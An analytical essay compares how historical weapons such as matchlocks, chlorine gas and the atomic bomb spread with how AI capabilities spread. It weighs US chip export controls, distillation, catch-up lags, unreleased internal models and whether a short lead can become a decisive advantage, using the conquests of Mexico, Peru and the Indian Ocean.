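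Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less reorganisation, so in Horowitz's account their cost did more to limit their spread. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required new careers, tactics and training, and very few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little, and many newer armed groups took it up, but older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

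By this account the matchlock was fairly cheap but required a lot of organisational change, which fits the short lag before a first copy and the long lag before effective use. But a historian who sees an army reject a weapon may too easily conclude that the army could not change. Ming officers on the northern frontier had practical reasons to keep their handguns, including the wind and the speed of Mongol cavalry.

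Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying weapons has become much harder, though people often assume it has become easier. A modern weapon has many more parts that must work together. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Imperial Germany commissioned a comparable battleship in 1909, three years after Britain's *Dreadnought*, and its industry already had most of the skills needed. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. It used Russian engines at first, even though Chinese hackers had stolen a great deal of American aircraft data.

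The comparison rests on only two main cases, and a rival may be able to threaten the best fighter with missiles instead of copying it. But it explains why stolen plans often disappoint, and it suggests that the hardest object to copy in AI is the chip, not the model. A model file works as soon as it is on suitable hardware, whereas making the most advanced chips requires lithography machines, which print circuits with ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the leading type, which has more than 100,000 parts.

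### Which AI inputs are chokepoints

The table applies the three conditions to a follower in China and to a typical follower in the gun trade.

| Input | Needed? | Hard to make or replace? | Can others withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltpetre and powder | Yes | Often, for years | Only with one dominant seller |
| Gun repairs | Yes | Only without local smiths | Sometimes |
| Cast-iron cannon | Useful, but bronze also worked | Yes, for decades | Partly; smugglers sold them |
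| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Largely, though resale and rental leak |
| Electricity | Yes | No; China generates over twice as much as the United States | No |
| Training data | Yes | Mostly no; the best worked answers are harder | Partly |
| Engineering skill | Yes | Slow to build up | Partly; people can move |

Electricity limits how fast American companies can build data centres, but nobody can use it as a chokepoint against China. Most training text is public. American companies can withhold the long worked answers that distillation collects, and have tried to. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, compared with 16 million in February. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences improved, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to a source in the Reuters report published by The Business Times. The American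 rebels similarly bought powder from Britain's rivals.

It is hard to withhold skill from a country with thousands of trained engineers, but the country may need chips to keep them. A Shanghai investor quoted in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* fears that China's best engineers will change jobs or leave the country if they have no chips to train models on.

That leaves advanced chips as the one strong candidate. They are easier to withhold than guns were because only a few companies make them. But thousands of companies resell chips or rent them out, which brings back the problem of merchants disobeying restrictions, as they did with guns.

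### The chip controls in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have found ways round the rules, including stockpiling, smuggling, front companies and data centres in third countries. In February 2026 a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy.

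Policy has moved in different directions. In January 2026 the US government began to consider sales of Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip to China case by case. The Chinese government then effectively blocked H200 imports so that Chinese companies would buy domestic chips. Dealers reportedly hold a large number of H200s in Hong Kong.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that computing power rented abroad made up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, Mint reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which came into force on 19 November 2026, targets the rented share. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or to their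 subsidiaries abroad.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a single chip:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. That would take 750 such chips a little over five months. A company could therefore train a model of 2024 quality below the threshold, but not a 2026 flagship in any useful time. To stop companies from combining many small rentals, the rule counts data centres that work together over a network as one.

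The rule also requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt from the limit on rented computing power. This exemption will be hard to enforce because the same chips can often switch between recommending videos and training a language model.

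Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so the full effect will not appear in any model released in 2026. But some companies acted at once. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

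### Zhipu's delay and DeepSeek's switch

One source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, and that the November chip rule could delay it further. Tom's Hardware relied on the Reuters story but attributed the delay to reduced access to chips. Zhipu's delay is therefore not yet evidence that the rule has slowed a model.

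Other companies have been clearer about chips. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Eddie Wu of Alibaba said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both companies are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. Moonshot rents its computing power, mostly abroad, and a source told Reuters that data centres in China could not make up for the loss of overseas capacity.

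DeepSeek has gone furthest towards domestic chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chips coped well with inference (running a finished model) but struggled with training. In September DeepSeek released versions of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, see this as a trade, since Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its hardware on and DeepSeek can't buy the chips its models need. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

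DeepSeek already serves many of its users from Huawei chips. In December it published the inference software it uses for this, and it claims that each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and the figures come from DeepSeek itself, but a company is unlikely to run a busy public service on chips that can't handle it.

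DeepSeek's training on Huawei chips is still only a plan. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says DeepSeek intends to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its next model. TechNode (2026), in *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, attributes the report to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper that cited unnamed industry sources.

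The specifications that Tom's Hardware compares suggest why running models came first. Nvidia's Rubin R200 does up to 50 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, 25 times the Ascend 950DT's 2 quadrillion. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data, is only about five times as high. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, while training depends more on arithmetic speed and on thousands of chips working together without faults.

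### Is the gap widening, or is demand moving?

The first argument that controls are widening the gap is about the quantity of computing power. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Figures from the Institute for Progress support that estimate. If rented and smuggled chips make up 45 percent of China's supply and all of them disappear, China keeps 55 percent, and a sixfold gap becomes 6 ÷ 0.55, or about 11 times. Enforcement will not be that complete, so the actual increase will probably be smaller.

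Older estimates of the gap differ. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 percent, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The 80,000 Hours estimate is 16 to 1. Such estimates depend on whether the researcher assigns a rented chip in Malaysia to its owner or its user.

The other reading is that controls mostly divert demand and speed up Chinese manufacturers' progress. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports on a study that reached this conclusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, though his company wants to sell the chips. Demand is moving abroad. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, and a consultant told Mint that middlemen might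 lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. Analysts in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expect severe short-term pressure, followed by a faster shift to domestic chips that will be hard to reverse.

Chinese factories are not yet ready for that shift. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and can't buy the best tools. Even so, the bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

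That forecast does not by itself show that controls are failing, because the domestic share of a market can rise when imports fall. Suppose China uses 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones. If foreign supply drops to 4 and domestic output stays at 40, the domestic share rises to 91 percent while total supply falls by more than half.

Both readings may also be right, at different dates. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the gap reaches 17 times by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly but falls to 5 times if it grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Strict controls could therefore leave China about as far behind in 2030 as looser ones would, or several times further. France similarly went from a severe saltpetre shortage in one war to having powder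 to export by the next.

As of late 2026, the evidence that the gap will widen in 2027 is stronger than the evidence for faster substitution, because rented capacity is disappearing now and nobody has yet shown that Chinese chips can train a leading model at full scale. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), another Global Times article, relays a CNBC report that the gap in model performance could widen through 2027. A forecast of faster substitution is harder to test, since Beijing was already pushing domestic chips and some of their growth would have happened without the November rule.

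### Data that would separate the two readings

| Measurement | If controls widen the gap | If they mainly divert demand |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power Chinese companies can use, wherever it is | Falls, or grows more slowly than before | Returns to its earlier path within a year or so |
| Usable output of SMIC and CXMT | Stays on its earlier trend | Rises clearly above that trend |
| Rents for chips in Europe, Japan and Central Asia | Little change | Rise as Chinese customers arrive |
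| DeepSeek V5 | Late, smaller than planned or moved back to Nvidia chips | Trained on Huawei chips at a cost near that of Nvidia |
| Lag of Chinese companies that rented abroad | Grows more than the lag of companies with stockpiles | Grows by about the same amount |

Total computing power is the most important of these and the hardest to find out, because smugglers and some data-centre owners hide what they have. Rents are easier to observe. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asia after the rule. This suggests that many Chinese customers have left, but it does not show whether they have found chips elsewhere.

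Comparing Alibaba with Moonshot would help to separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the distillation defences, which American developers strengthened only weeks earlier. Anthropic has accused both companies of distillation, so the defences should slow both, but Alibaba has a stockpile of chips and Moonshot rents them. If Moonshot's lag grows by four months after February 2027 and Alibaba's by one, the loss of rented chips is a likely cause of most of the difference. Alibaba is also much richer, so the comparison would be fair only if the two companies' lags had been changing at similar rates before the rule.

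## Whether digital copying makes AI leads shorter than any weapons lead

The strongest support for step 4 of the argument, that AI leads will be short, is that software is easy to copy. The holder of a model's weights can copy the file for the price of a disk and send it across the world in hours, and every copy is identical. A smith who wanted a second musket had to forge it from scratch, and each of his guns came out slightly different. If the smiths of Tanegashima copied the matchlock within two years despite these obstacles, AI developers should catch up faster than any army ever has.

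### Having the file and running the model

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but running it requires chips. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of the 2.8-terabyte Kimi K3 in memory takes 35 of them, worth roughly $1 million. Compressing the weights lowers the cost, but a company with millions of customers has to run many copies at once.

To copy a model, a follower also needs its weights, and the leading American developers do not release the weights of their best models. A trader who had sold a musket could refuse to sell more powder, but he could not make the musket stop working. Anthropic, by contrast, can cut off a customer's access to its models by closing the account. Whether anyone can copy a strong model therefore depends on its owner, whose policy may change. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples of companies moving both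 towards and away from open models. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later moved towards keeping its next ones closed, at least at first. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a motive.

A follower without the model's weights can train its own model on the original's answers, but the copy loses some ability. DeepSeek trained student models of several sizes on R1's output, and Epoch AI compares them. On a hard American mathematics exam, R1 solved 80 percent of the problems, a student with 7 billion weights solved 56 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29 percent. On an easier set of problems, the smallest student solved 84 percent and R1 solved 97 percent.

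Epoch AI also asks whether copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ideas spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But richer firms can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their models, and if both sides adopt the same trick, the tenfold gap remains. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day it came out would have to train its own, which might take three months. Distillation is the method that most clearly favours the poorer firm, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it.

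The Japanese smiths took one to two years to catch up and open-weight developers now take about three to seven months, so AI followers are roughly two to eight times as fast. That gap is smaller than the difference in copying costs suggests, because the AI followers in these measurements train new models until the scores match instead of copying files. Training is slow and expensive, as forging a barrel was.

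### Leads in other weapons

The table below gives each lead as the time from the leader's first test, use or deployment to the follower's. The missile dates come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and the others from general histories.

| Weapon | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | Byzantine Empire, 670s | No confirmed copy of the recipe | Centuries |
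| Chlorine gas | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 5 months |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 36 months |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | About 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 60 months |

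Some weapons leads have been as short as AI leads. Britain used chlorine gas five months after Germany did, a lag in the middle of the range for AI. Bostrom lists six Cold War races, including satellites and human spaceflight, with gaps of one to 60 months. He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. The AI figures are at the short end of that range.

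Leads are shortest over rivals that already have most of what they need. British industry made chlorine before the First World War, and Soviet engineers were building their own long-range missiles long before the Americans deployed any. Easy copying mattered little in either case. The same is true of AI, where DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot were all training large models before they matched any particular American one.

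The atomic bomb shows that copying information can achieve little by itself. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test, and the bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 closely followed the American design. Soviet engineers spent much of those four years finding uranium, building a reactor and extracting plutonium. An AI developer with stolen training plans but few chips would be in a similar position.

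The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted either nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a match. The first Soviet device, tested in 1953, got only part of its energy from fusion and could not be scaled up the way the American design could. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the American type in 1955. Measurements of AI lags also depend on how a match is defined.

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed from tubes. Very few people knew the recipe, and rivals could not work it out from the product. In 812 Bulgarian forces captured 36 of the tubes and a stock of the liquid, but there is no record that they ever used them. The Byzantines kept the secret so long that they eventually seem to have lost it themselves. However, Arab forces had their own burning liquids within about two centuries, so the Byzantines lost their lead while the recipe was still secret.

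### Models the public has not seen

Public measurements start the clock when a company releases a model, but the company has had the model for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before it released Fable. The lag between the two developers' finished models is:

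true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The true lag is a little under seven months if the public lag is four months, the leader's delay is 114 days and the follower's delay is one month. The one month is a guess, and if the follower waits as long as the leader, the true lag equals the public lag of four months.

The correction has no upper limit if a company never releases a model. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, relays Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew about discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that the companies' next models surpassed everything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control, and that the public might never get some of them. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria,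 and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A public comparison would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra for the weeks when only OpenAI's staff could use it.

Outsiders can check some of these claims in mathematics, because they can verify a proof without access to the model that wrote it. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Four weeks later, it released a broad range of further results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and still described the model behind them as internal. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the help of a research version of Claude. Volunteers who maintain Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, said they had verified it.

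The checks on OpenAI's mathematical results have limits. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In late October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on sound foundations, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists considered it. The results are good evidence that companies hold stronger models than they sell, but poor evidence of how much stronger those models are outside mathematics.

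Governments have hidden this kind of lead before. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method that three American academics discovered independently in 1977. GCHQ revealed this only in 1997, so for twenty years the Americans wrongly appeared to have the lead.

Gunmakers could keep a new gun secret, but an army could benefit from it only by using it in battle, where the enemy would see it. An AI laboratory can use an unreleased model every day without showing it to outsiders. Its usable lead may still be smaller than its lead in capability, because a company has to restrict a model it cannot reliably control.

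### AI that speeds up AI research

One of the main uses for an unreleased AI model is helping to build its successor, by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. A better musket did not help a smith forge barrels. If the leader has the best model for AI research, its lead could grow.

Both leading companies publish figures on how much their models help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of Anthropic's. Staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025.

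The first two figures probably exaggerate the gain. More code does not always mean more progress, and people judge their own speed badly. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They cite a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, which found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

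OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, succeed at research work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work.

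OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people does as well as a full team without agents, each remaining person does the work of about 1.7 people (1 ÷ 0.6). That is much less than Anthropic's fourfold figure, though it comes from a different company and a hypothetical question.

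Cunningham and colleagues ask when this help would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

The first quantity, how much more efficient training becomes as research effort grows, is set at 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is 6.5, so a 1 percent improvement in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's index. The condition therefore holds if each extra point makes research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

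To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9 percent per point. On these numbers, one extra point eventually produces about 0.6 of a point more, which produces a smaller gain in turn, and the total comes to a little over two points. At 15 percent, each point would produce another full point, and the gains would not shrink.

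The 9 percent estimate could be too high or too low. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4 percent a point. If the whole fourfold rise came during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent gain was 17 percent a point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so although they find that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, they do not rule out that it soon will be.

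A lead can widen well before that threshold. Suppose two developers are 8 points apart, the average gap between closed and open models in early 2026, and each uses its own best model for research. If each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, the leader's research would be twice as productive as the follower's. If productivity had only doubled over the 16 points, the leader's research would be 1.4 times as productive. But the follower can also use the leader's public models, so the gap that matters may be only between those and the models the leader keeps for internal use. If that gap were 3 points, the leader's research would be about 30 percent more productive at 9 percent a point.

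The leader could be held back because researchers need chips to test ideas, however many their AI systems produce. Its models may also run short of good training data or improve only at tasks that are easy to check. But the need for chips favours the leader over its followers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better methods had improved early-stage training efficiency by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and by 1.5 times at small scale. A developer with few chips would get less from the same discovery. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between companies could turn into large differences in power, but this is a plausible inference rather than a result, because their models do not include two competing companies.

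### The falling cost of catching up

The main factor shortening AI leads is that each level of ability takes less and less compute to reach. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, estimates the rate of decline. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, it lists the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year by the median of these lines and about 57 a year by a weighted average. An older estimate, which left out the later stages of training, was a factor of three a year.

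The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, so the average means little by itself. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. A critic in the comments pointed out that developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, which makes catching up look cheaper than it is. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year at one level.

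Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* puts the fall in training compute at a factor of about six a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, although the best scores required more expensive models. Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models within a year.

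These rates show how long a follower with fewer chips has to wait before it can afford to match the leader:

wait in months = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

| Yearly fall in training compute | Follower has a third of the leader's compute | Follower has a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 7 months | 15 months |
| 20 times | 4 months | 9 months |
| 60 times | 3 months | 7 months |

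The measured lags of about four to seven months fit several of these combinations, so they cannot show which rate is right. The formula does show why chip controls might have a limited effect on the lag. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the American advantage in computing power doubles. If Chinese training runs shrank in proportion, the lag would grow by about three months with a 20-fold yearly fall, and by four to five months with a sixfold one.

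But by the time a follower can afford to match an old model, the leader has a better one. Interconnects expects the best closed models to keep making more valuable tasks possible, which would leave open models always trying to catch up.

The cost of catching up also falls partly because followers learn from the leader's models, so a leader that kept its best models private would slow its followers down. Publishing those models' results, as OpenAI did with its proofs, would still show rivals that such results were possible.

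### The claim that survives

Step 4 holds in a narrower form. Once a company releases a model, rivals that already train large models and have at least a tenth of its computing power will probably match it within about a year, and every later follower will pay less. Most weapons spread more slowly, though chlorine gas and long-range missiles spread about as quickly. The speed depends more on competition and cheaper training than on the ease of copying files.

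The narrower claim does not cover unreleased models. Epoch AI estimates from simulations that its index could detect a twofold acceleration in progress within two or three months, but only if the scores include the accelerating models. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, the measured lag would shrink as rivals caught up with its last public model, even if its actual lead was growing.

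## Whether a short lead can be decisive

Step 5 of the argument is that a short lead cannot be decisive. Figures on how quickly guns or models spread aren't enough to tell whether this is true, because that also depends on how much a leader can do before its rivals catch up.

A leader has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is the usual definition, which Nick Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence* and *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* repeats. No gunpowder empire came close to world domination, so the firearm cases can test only whether a leader gained lasting control over the particular rivals it faced.

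### The time it takes to convert a lead

A short lead is decisive if at least one of these conditions holds:

- C < L, or
- the leader's early gains stop the rival from copying.

A lead is decisive if C, the time the leader needs to turn its edge into control, is shorter than L, the time the rival needs to become strong enough to resist. If L is seven months, a leader that needs three months will win, but one that needs two years is too slow unless it can use those seven months to seize the rival's workshops or cut off its supplies. Doing so lengthens L and gives the leader more time to gain control.

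L differs somewhat from the lags measured in earlier sections. Defending is often easier than conquering, so a rival may be able to resist with weapons well short of the leader's best. But owning the weapon may not be enough. When Japan invaded in 1592, Korea had matchlocks but was keeping them in its armoury instead of using them.

### Three conquests

Kokotajlo argues, in effect, in his essay on the conquistadors that C can be very short even when the leader's edge is modest. He says he is not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail when he wrote it.

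Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of more than 200,000 people, where he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. He then marched back to the coast, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and took the survivors into his army. In 1520 an uprising drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and at least 80,000 local allies, and the city fell that August.

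Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He got a meeting with the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then attacked the emperor's escort and took him hostage. The Spanish later ruled through another Inca, Manco, who escaped and rebelled. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spanish also fought a war among themselves, and the last Inca resistance ended in 1572.

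Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who took Goa, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In 1506 he helped his king plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, and in Kokotajlo's account he completed the plan by 1513. In several battles his opponents had more cannons and gunpowder than he did, and he had no help from plague or civil war.

Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains the conquistadors' success. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and leaving. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He suggests that the conquistadors also had skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from earlier conquests. They knew when they could break their word and how to win allies, while their opponents had never dealt with such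 people. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning, little knowledge of the region and serious internal quarrels.

### The condition applied to the conquests

The conquest of Mexico easily meets the first condition. Cortés took 28 months from landing to victory. The smiths of Tanegashima copied a matchlock in less time, but they were experienced ironworkers, and the Aztecs did not smelt iron. Still, the Aztecs adapted captured Spanish swords by tying them to long poles for use against horses, according to the conquistador Bernal Díaz. They also captured a cannon, but Nahua accounts say they threw it into the lake. Afterwards, Spanish law restricted Native people's access to swords, guns and horses, so the conquest also slowed later copying.

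The answer for Peru depends on which date counts as victory. Pizarro held the emperor within months and Cuzco within a year or so, and nobody could have learned to make guns in that time. But Manco's rebels had had more than three years to study the Spanish. Spanish accounts describe rebels with captured swords, horses and a few guns, and Manco himself on horseback with a lance, but they still lost. If C runs to 1572, it is forty years, far longer than most gunmakers took to copy a matchlock. By then the Spanish controlled the coast and most of the population, and the rebels held a remote region without ironworks or a steady supply of powder, so the early Spanish gains had stopped the copying.

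In the Indian Ocean neither condition applies to guns, because the opponents already had them. Subrahmanyam and Parker point out that the Portuguese in India repeatedly said Asia was not like America. The Portuguese advantage was in ships that could carry heavy cannon and forts built to withstand artillery. Albuquerque also achieved less than Kokotajlo's account suggests. He gained lasting bases, but not control over his rivals. His attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and by the middle of the century large amounts of pepper were again reaching Egypt by that route.

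| Conquest | Time taken | Could opponents copy the weapons in time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 28 months | No; they had no ironworking | Control before copying was possible |
| Peru | About a year to take Cuzco, 40 to end resistance | They captured some but could not supply them | Early gains cut off copying |
| Indian Ocean | 1506–1515 for the main ports | They already had guns | Ports, but no control over the large states |

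Subrahmanyam and Parker make a similar distinction. They write that even a slight military advantage was decisive against technologically isolated societies, but that it was "simply not possible" for a force like Pizarro's to destroy the Mughal Empire. Europeans began to expand against the strongest Asian states only after about 1650, when competition among themselves had produced further innovations. A rival that already has the technology can still lose to a leader that keeps improving it.

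### What the critics dispute

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease, not technology or cunning, explained the Spanish victories. Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, argued this, since Old World infections, above all smallpox, killed a large part of the population of the Americas. Kokotajlo at first partly conceded and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading what he calls "three giant history books", he withdrew the limit and stood by his original claims, though he doesn't name the books in his note.

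There is a decent case that disease alone does not explain these conquests. Disease did not help Albuquerque. Cortés landed with about a thousandth of the troops of Tenochtitlan, so even if disease had destroyed nine-tenths of the city's strength, he would still have faced odds of a hundred to one. This calculation may understate the effect of disease, because an army that loses nine-tenths of its people may lose much more than nine-tenths of its strength when few are left to give orders or bring food. However, the worst losses came over the century after the city fell, and smallpox killed Cortés's allies too.

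The objection about allies is stronger. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that Native warriors did most of the fighting and that the Spanish won largely because their opponents were divided. Kokotajlo's own figures support this, with 80 to 200 allies for every Spaniard in Cortés's final assault. It is therefore misleading to say that 1,000 men defeated an empire, because a very large coalition did. The Spanish took control afterwards, partly by breaking their treaties. Kokotajlo can accept this because he counts diplomacy as part of the edge, but the edge then depends on finding a hated empire with discontented neighbours.

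Restall also notes that seizing a ruler was a routine Spanish method by 1519, which fits Kokotajlo's view that experience of earlier conquests mattered more than one commander's genius.

Later history gives less support to the idea that a short lead can be decisive. Restall considers it a myth that the Spanish conquest was complete, and one Maya kingdom in what is now Guatemala stayed independent until 1697. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African powers before the late eighteenth century, and kept their footholds largely by deferring to local rulers. The Dutch lost Taiwan to the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong in 1662. Omani forces took Muscat from the Portuguese in 1650 and Mombasa in 1698.

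Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes and says the conquistadors' victories were not a few among many failed attempts, but this is doubtful. The conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The Portuguese also lost to the Ming fleet off Guangdong, in the fights that supplied China with its first Frankish guns.

Chile is the most useful example of a failed conquest, because the Spanish advanced slowly enough for the other side to learn. The Mapuche leader Lautaro had been a servant of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and knew how his cavalry fought. In 1553 Lautaro's forces killed Valdivia. The Mapuche also took up horses, and after an uprising in 1598 they drove the Spanish from their towns south of the Biobío river and stayed independent until the 1880s. The Spanish had much the same weapons as in Peru but never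 gained enough early control to stop their opponents from adapting.

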